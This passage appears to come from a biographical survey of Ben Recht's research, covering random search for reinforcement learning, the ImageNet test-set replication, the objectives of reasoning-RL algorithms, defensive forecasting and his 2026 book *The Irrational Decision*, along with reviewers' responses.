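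*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments in which the inner layers' weight matrices had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones.

SGD may matter less than Zhang and colleagues suspected. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider choosing a network at random from all those that fit the training data, with no preference for simpler ones. If a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, is enough to explain the data, then a network chosen this way from a larger architecture, W units wide and D layers deep, has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The larger architecture can reproduce the small network in an enormous number of ways, since many weights in its unused parts can vary freely. These settings far outnumber the ones that fit the training data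 but fail elsewhere. The result shows that a good optimizer is not always necessary, but it depends on the small network existing, and nobody could make such a random choice for a network of realistic size.

### The "alchemy" speech

In December 2017 Rahimi, by then at Google, accepted the Test of Time Award for random features with a speech he and Recht had written together. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said, as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody properly understood. Alchemists also made useful discoveries, but they believed they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured diseases. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi wrote in a blog post that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but that AI had become too important to society for such methods.

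Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices nearly always come before their theory. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the airplane preceded the aerodynamics of flight. He thought theorists naturally study simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance.

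LeCun also considered the speech dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the networks came without guarantees, even though they worked, and had turned to "provable" convex methods instead. He compared this to searching for car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else. His list of these methods included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award. He wrote that anyone unhappy with the state of the theory should work on it.

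LeCun's examples show that a device can work before anybody understands it, but Rahimi had not denied this. Much of what Rahimi wanted does not require theory. At ICLR in 2018, he and several colleagues proposed removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked, and running basic sanity tests on its results. Recht took much the same approach in his next experiments, testing how much of a complicated method was necessary.

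### Random search and the control of simulated bodies

In reinforcement learning, a program follows a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on the current state of a system. It adjusts the policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Researchers often compared methods on tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, where the program had to make a body, such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid, move forward. Most leading methods used neural networks and had become more complicated over time.

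Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, looked for the simplest method that would do. Horia Mania and Aurelia Guy were also in Recht's department at Berkeley. Their policy is linear, which means that the action is a table of numbers M multiplied by the state. The method draws a random change δ to the table and runs the simulation twice, once with a little of the change added to M and once with the same amount subtracted. If adding it earns 320 points and subtracting it earns 300, the method moves M in the direction of δ, in proportion to the difference of 20. With several random changes per step, the update is

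M ← M + (α / bσ) Σₖ [r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ)] δₖ,

where r is the reward, ν the size of the trial changes and α the size of the step.

This idea is at least 50 years old. Mania and colleagues added three refinements. They divided each step by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, because on the humanoid the rewards varied much more as training went on. They rescaled the measurements that make up the state, so that one ranging from 90 to 100 would not outweigh one ranging from −1 to 1. And they used only the b changes that had led to the highest rewards. The table shows the average number of simulated runs, over three attempts, that each method needed to reach a set reward.

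| Task | Random search | Natural gradient | TRPO, with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

Random search scored below TRPO on Walker2d, and on HalfCheetah it reached a reward of only about 5,000 after ten million time steps, against about 11,500 for a method called soft actor-critic. The table slightly overstates its performance, since it shows the best of four versions for each task, and the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers. But random search needed little computing power. On a machine with 48 processors, the humanoid learned to walk within 21 minutes in half of the attempts. The fastest other method took about 10 minutes with 1,440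 processors.

Random search took little computation, so Mania and colleagues could check how reliable the usual comparisons were. Reinforcement learning depends on random numbers, and the starting value used to generate them, called the seed, can determine whether an attempt succeeds. Most papers reported fewer than ten seeds. With 100 seeds, random search succeeded about 70 percent of the time on five of the tasks, but only 20 percent on Walker2d. Some seeds produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. A comparison based on three seeds can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order by chance.

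The scores could also be misleading. The humanoid earned 5 points for every time step in which it did not fall, so it could collect almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. One earlier paper had counted 2,500 points as success. Mania and colleagues required 6,000 and left out the 5-point bonus during training because it led their method to policies that made the humanoid stand still.

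They recommended adding a test for which the best possible result is known. The linear quadratic regulator, a classical problem in control theory, concerns a system whose state x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise,

where u is the action. The aim is to keep a quadratic cost, which grows with the size of both the state and the action, as low as possible. If A and B are known, the best policy can be calculated exactly, and it is linear. If they are unknown, the program has to learn from trials. Random search found nearly optimal policies, but it needed more trials than methods that first estimate A and B.

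How many trials are necessary was the subject of Stephen Tu's doctoral thesis, *Sample Complexity Bounds for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2019), which Recht supervised. Tu went on to Google's robotics research and then to a professorship at the University of Southern California. Recht also studied the question with Mania, Sarah Dean and Nikolai Matni, in a paper published in 2020. Reinforcement learning has since become a way to train language models to reason, and the publication database CSAuthors lists an October 2025 paper by Recht on the subject, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

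### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade. Each time they kept a change because it raised the score, they risked fitting their models to the peculiarities of those images. To check for this, Recht and his Berkeley colleagues Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets in the same way as the old ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). According to a footnote, "Ben did none of the work" and the names are in alphabetical order.

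For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals and matched the original mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate student co-authors acted as the original labellers. For ImageNet, the researchers collected Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that belonged to a given class. The grids included some original test images so that the researchers could measure how often workers selected them. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers then chose ten new images with similar selection rates.

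Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
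| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain these drops, because with 10,000 images it would rarely shift a score by more than one point. The two main possible explanations are that researchers had overfitted the old test images or that the new images were harder.

Later models' lead over earlier ones grew on the new images, which is evidence against overfitting. They had been through more rounds of tuning on the original test images, so overfitting should have inflated their original scores the most, and their lead should have shrunk. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point lead became about eleven points. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69, so a ten-point lead became about seventeen. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that overfitting might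 have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the ranking, but the later models' improvement over earlier ones was real.

Harder images are the more likely cause of the drop. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original ImageNet test set when the new images' selection rate among workers matched the original's. It was 3 points lower when the researchers chose images with a middling selection rate, and 2 points higher when they chose the images workers had selected most often. All three new sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

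The drop was puzzling because workers had selected the matched images about as often as the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of it to noise in the selection rates. With only about ten workers per image, some unclear pictures get a high rate by luck, and matching on the measured rate adds them to the new test set. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The best models have since passed 90 percent on the original ImageNet test, so the scores in the table are out of date.

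Recht and colleagues concluded that it is surprisingly hard to reproduce the distribution of a dataset, the imagined endless supply from which its images are a random sample. Most theory of generalization assumes such a supply. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, do without it and compare the old data directly with the new. For kernel methods and other models that fit the data exactly with the smallest norm, they show that

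average squared error on new data ≤ D² (‖f₂‖² − ‖f₁‖²).

Here f₁ is the smallest-norm function that fits the old data, and f₂ is the smallest-norm function that fits both the old and new data. D measures how large a function of norm 1 can be at the new points if it is zero at all the old ones, so D is small when the new points resemble the old.

In the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and the answer 5, the fitted weights were (1, 2), with a squared norm of 5. For a new point (2, 1), they predict 4. If the true answer is 7, the weights that fit both points are (3, 1), and the squared norm grows by 5 to 10. D² is 1.8 here, so the limit is 1.8 × 5 = 9, which is exactly the squared error, (7 − 4)². If the true answer is 4, the norm does not grow and the error is zero. Assumptions about probability can be added afterwards to estimate how large D and the growth in the norm are likely to be.

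## Books, blog and present role, 2022 to 2026

Recht is still a professor at Berkeley. In August 2026 he wrote on his blog, arg min, that he had not joined the AI company Anthropic or taken leave (Recht, 2026, *Fall Semester Announcements*). He taught a graduate seminar on forecasting that autumn and planned to teach undergraduate probability in spring 2027.

The seminar combined mathematics with history and sociology, and Recht's writing has come to do the same. The "alchemy" speech and the ImageNet study were about whether researchers could trust their own methods and scores. Since then he has asked how people came to regard a computer's way of making decisions as the rational one, and which decisions it suits.

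Recht published two textbooks in 2022. *Optimization for Data Analysis*, written with Stephen Wright and circulated in draft as *Optimization for Modern Data Analysis*, teaches the algorithms that fit models to data. It begins with gradient descent, then covers stochastic gradient descent, problems with constraints, functions with sharp corners, and how to calculate gradients in neural networks. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, written with Moritz Hardt, is a broader introduction to machine learning. It covers prediction, generalization and the history of datasets, then turns to cause and effect and to sequential decisions. Those last topics need to be covered separately because a model that predicts which patients will recover may not help in choosing their treatment.

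### The Irrational Decision

*The Irrational Decision*, Recht's first book for general readers, came out in March 2026. Its subject is what he calls mathematical rationality. In the 1940s, according to the publisher's description in Ingram Academic's *The Irrational Decision*, mathematicians wanted computers to act as ideal rational agents, and they settled on a definition that makes every decision a statistical question of risk. In the standard version, the decision-maker gives each possible state of the world s a probability P(s), gives each action a in each state a loss L(a, s), and picks the action with the smallest average loss,

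Σₛ P(s) L(a, s).

For example, suppose the chance of rain is 30 percent, getting wet is a loss of 10 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 2. Leaving the umbrella at home means an average loss of 3, so the rational choice is to take it. The calculation is easy once the numbers are chosen, but it doesn't help two people who disagree about how bad it is to get wet.

Recht follows four tools that developed around this definition: optimization, game theory, randomized experiments and statistical prediction. Bultheel's (2026) review of *The Irrational Decision* traces the account from wartime computing to machine learning and the psychology of judgment. Recht does not present recent AI as a break with this past. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* mentions a footnote in which he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once mocked his own research as a revival of 1930s optimization.

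One of the book's cases is finding the cheapest adequate diet, a problem the economist George Stigler studied around 1940. It is a linear program, a problem of minimizing one weighted sum, here the total price, subject to limits on others, here the amounts of each nutrient. Suppose a euro's worth of flour supplies 10 units of energy and 2 of protein, a euro's worth of beans supplies 4 of each, and a person needs 24 units of energy and 8 of protein a day. Flour alone would cost 4 euros and beans alone 6. The cheapest diet is 2 euros of flour and 1 of beans, which meets both needs exactly.

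Stigler's version had dozens of foods. He arrived at a diet of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans that cost less than $40 a year. In 1947 a team with desk calculators used George Dantzig's new simplex method to find the exact minimum, which was only 24 cents cheaper. The calculation took about 120 person-days. But Recht says of the result, "You wouldn't call that a diet," in BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*. A planner can add limits for variety or taste, but someone has to think of each one and turn it into a number.

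Computer chips suited the method much better. Engineers built them from standard cells, which reduced the design to placing and connecting ready-made parts. They could then use simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse layout so that it does not get stuck on one that is only better than similar layouts. Better chips ran larger optimizations, which helped engineers design better chips. Recht stresses that this worked because a chip, unlike a society, is sealed and controlled.

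The most important step in Recht's argument is his response to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that statistical formulas often predicted outcomes better than clinicians did. Recht accepts the finding but limits it to problems with a clearly defined outcome, good data and comparable past cases. To compare a person with a formula, someone must first define the outcome and the score, which is exactly what a computer needs, so the comparison favours the machine from the start. In Recht's view, engineers can build a machine to beat people at anything where the human advantage can be measured, but nobody can automate a task if its actions, outcomes and measurements can't be specified.

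Some decisions have no shared goal. A town with money for either a playground or a fire station could calculate the effects of each, but no calculation settles whose wishes should count more. Recht writes, "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose," a line Kyunghyun Cho quotes in his review, *The Irrational Decision by Recht*.

### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked the book, and several agreed that the crucial choices are made before any computation begins. Dan Davies, in *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, points out that people often measure something because it is convenient, and that choosing what to measure is an easy way to bias the result without anyone noticing. Cho, a machine learning researcher, notes that a decision can be best on average without being best for a particular person.

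The political scientist Henry Farrell, a friend of Recht's, admires the book's idea that machine learning has a "sweet spot" of problems too messy for an exact formula but regular enough to predict. In his review, *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, he concedes that the only real way to find out whether a problem lies there is to try, so the idea explains past successes better than it predicts the next one. Recht says, for example, that nobody knows how to define a good driver as a clean statistical outcome, yet Farrell notes that engineers have steadily widened the conditions in which self-driving cars work.

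In *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, Andy Hedgecock objects that Recht only touches on who owns the data and the systems. The book's link to computers is also loose in places. Its later examples include clinical trials, cancer screening and behavioural economics, where the trouble usually comes from rigid rules that an official could apply by hand. Clear goals are not always enough, either. Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, have clear measures of success, such as speed and memory use, but they still rely on rules of thumb because a full search would take too long.

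### Clear goals and the gains that METR measured

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published evidence on the claim about clear goals in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

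Recht's argument predicts the gains on checkable tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify an answer, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much.

The strict form of Recht's claim, that automating a task requires a clean measure of success at that task, is wrong, because models have improved on hard-to-score tasks that have no such measure. These gains suggest that skills learned from text or from checkable problems carry over. But somebody can still tell better work from worse on these tasks, or METR could not have reported an improvement. The people arguing over the playground and the fire station have no common standard, so METR's results don't address that part of Recht's case.

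### What training on right answers maximizes

Checkable answers are also central to how companies train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Several algorithms do this with different formulas. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that each algorithm performs stochastic gradient ascent, the version of SGD that maximizes a function instead of minimizing it. The function being maximized increases with p, the model's probability of answering a question correctly.

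Let ∇p be the gradient of p, the direction of change in the model's weights that raises p fastest. The simplest method gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. On average it moves the weights along ∇p, so it maximizes p. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages over the right ones, which divides the average step by p. Since ∇p/p is the gradient of log p, this method maximizes log p.

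GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin √p].

So GRPO maximizes the arcsine of the square root of p, a function that people would be unlikely to choose as a goal. The table shows how strongly each method multiplies ∇p when it samples many answers per question.

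| Chance of a right answer | Simple reward | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 10 |

The multipliers change when the model writes fewer answers. If it writes eight answers to a question that it gets right 1 percent of the time, all eight are wrong in about 92 percent of attempts, and rejection sampling then has no correct answers to train on. The average multiplier for rejection sampling on that question falls from 100 to about 8.

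Under all three methods, the best model is one that gets everything right. The methods differ when improving on one question means doing worse on another. Rejection sampling puts the most weight on questions that the model usually fails, while GRPO also puts heavy weight on questions that the model almost always gets right. Anyone who picks an algorithm therefore also chooses how to weigh questions against each other, perhaps without noticing.

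### Forecasts that need no understanding

A forecaster's method also depends on how forecasts are scored. Suppose it rained on three of the last ten days, and the forecaster wants the single number that would have had the lowest total penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, the answer is 30 percent. If it is the absolute error, the answer is 0, because lowering the forecast from 30 percent to 0 removes the penalty on the seven dry days and only slightly increases it on the three rainy ones. In *Every Day You See One More Card* (3 September 2026), Recht tells his seminar that the way people evaluate a track record leads to particular forecasting algorithms. He later calls this "metrical determinism".

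*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys an extreme case, defensive forecasting, which produces predictions by correcting past mistakes, without any model of what causes the events. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed the method in 2005. The simplest version tries to make the average forecast match the share of days on which the event happens. The forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the total is positive, past forecasts were too low, so the next forecast is 1. If it is negative, the next forecast is 0. If it is zero, any forecast will do, such as 0.5.

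| Day | Total before | Forecast | Rain? | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes (1) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | no (0) | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | yes (1) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | yes (1) | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | no (0) | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0 | yes (1) | 0.5 |

The forecasts average 0.58, and it rained on 0.67 of the days. The sum of the differences between forecasts and outcomes always stays between -1 and 1, so after 1,000 days the two averages would differ by at most 0.001, whatever the weather. But the forecaster was certain and wrong on four of the six days.

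A stricter test might require the errors to average out separately in winter, or among days with similar forecasts. The forecaster then keeps a list of totals, S, and multiplies each day's error by a list of numbers φ(p), which describe the day and the forecast p. If y is the outcome, the squared size of the list changes to

‖S + (y − p)φ(p)‖² = ‖S‖² + 2(y − p) S·φ(p) + (y − p)²‖φ(p)‖².

The forecaster looks for a p that makes S·φ(p) zero, which removes the middle term. If S·φ(p) is positive for every p, a forecast of 1 keeps the middle term from being positive, and if it is always negative, a forecast of 0 does the same. One of these cases always applies if φ changes smoothly with p. Each day then adds at most ‖φ(p)‖² to the squared size of the list. If ‖φ(p)‖ is at most 1, the totals after T days are at most √T, and the average errors at most 1/√T. Random outcomes drawn with the forecast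 probabilities would produce errors of about that size, so the test cannot distinguish the actual outcomes from random ones.

In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (6 November 2026), Recht concludes that people can predict a system well without understanding it, although understanding it should help them predict it to some extent. He points out that superforecasters, people with unusually good records, advise beginners to start from how often similar past events ended a certain way and then adjust, which a computer program could do in much the same way.

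The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion than his warning that forecasters only seem to know something. The six forecasts above have an average squared error of 0.71, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. Defensive methods can handle squared error too, but they only guarantee doing about as well as the best rule in a set chosen beforehand. If every rule in the set is poor, the forecast will be poor too. A good score therefore doesn't prove understanding, but a forecaster who keeps beating strong rivals on new questions may well have some.

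Recht sees some value in forecasting. In *Beyond the Forecast* (4 December 2026), he says that nobody can predict the time and place of an earthquake, but that estimates of how often earthquakes occur help set building policy. He calls macroeconomic forecasting a failed project and says that epidemic forecasting "met its match" in the COVID pandemic. He advises imagining what might happen and planning for the bad cases. In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* (16 October 2026), he grants that neural networks now predict better than models built from expert knowledge, but he thinks they lack an explanation, and that finding one takes experiments.

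In *Qualitative Forecasts* (23 November 2026), Recht describes his failed attempt to automate expert judgment. The psychologist Gary Klein had described firefighters and doctors as pattern recognizers, so Recht thought machine learning should be able to copy them. He gave up after six months and concluded that people match a situation to stories from experience rather than minimize an average error.

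### Artificial general intelligence and benchmarks

Recht is harshest about predictions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and of the superintelligence that might follow. *Fall Semester Announcements* makes fun of forecasts that AI could do everything taught in a computer science degree by late 2026 and would go rogue the following spring. The date of the second forecast has not yet arrived, but the first looks less absurd given METR's finding that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks.

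In *The Doom Franchise* (17 November 2026), he likens people who warn that AI will kill everyone to earlier predictors of the apocalypse, and says computers add an "illusory objectivity". His examples are Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass famine in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer simulation to warn of environmental collapse. Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but it cannot show that current AI trends will flatten, and the one METR tracks has kept rising.

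*The Rationality of the Language Machines*, a May 2026 post republished by Theory of Computing Report, is more mixed. Recht calls language models "incredible at making code faster", better than any automatic tuning tool he had tried. But he compares asking a chatbot how to run a life or a business to consulting a magic eight ball. He also dismisses the idea that intelligence means pursuing a single objective, a view he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

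The same post complains that developers still measure progress by average benchmark scores and improve their models "by blindly optimizing without understanding". Recht's ImageNet study gives that practice some support, since the models that did best on the old images mostly did best on the new ones too. Hardt has since written a book on benchmarks, and according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

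Jessica Dai, whom Recht advises, worked with him, Paula Gradu and Inioluwa Deborah Raji on *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025). The paper describes a way to use complaints from a system's users to find serious harm to a small group, which an average can hide. If a group makes up 10 percent of users but files 30 of the first 100 reports, for example, the method tests whether the excess is too large to be chance. It can repeat the test after every report without raising the overall risk of a false alarm, and it corrects for the number of groups it checks. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to be at greater risk, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

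However, the group may be more willing to complain. If its members report three times as often as other users after the same harm, they would file about a quarter of the reports without suffering more harm than anyone else. The conclusion therefore depends on assumptions about who reports, and the complaints alone are not enough to check them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes the broader case for such systems, arguing that individual reports can reveal problems that a central evaluation misses and that combining them makes it possible to act.
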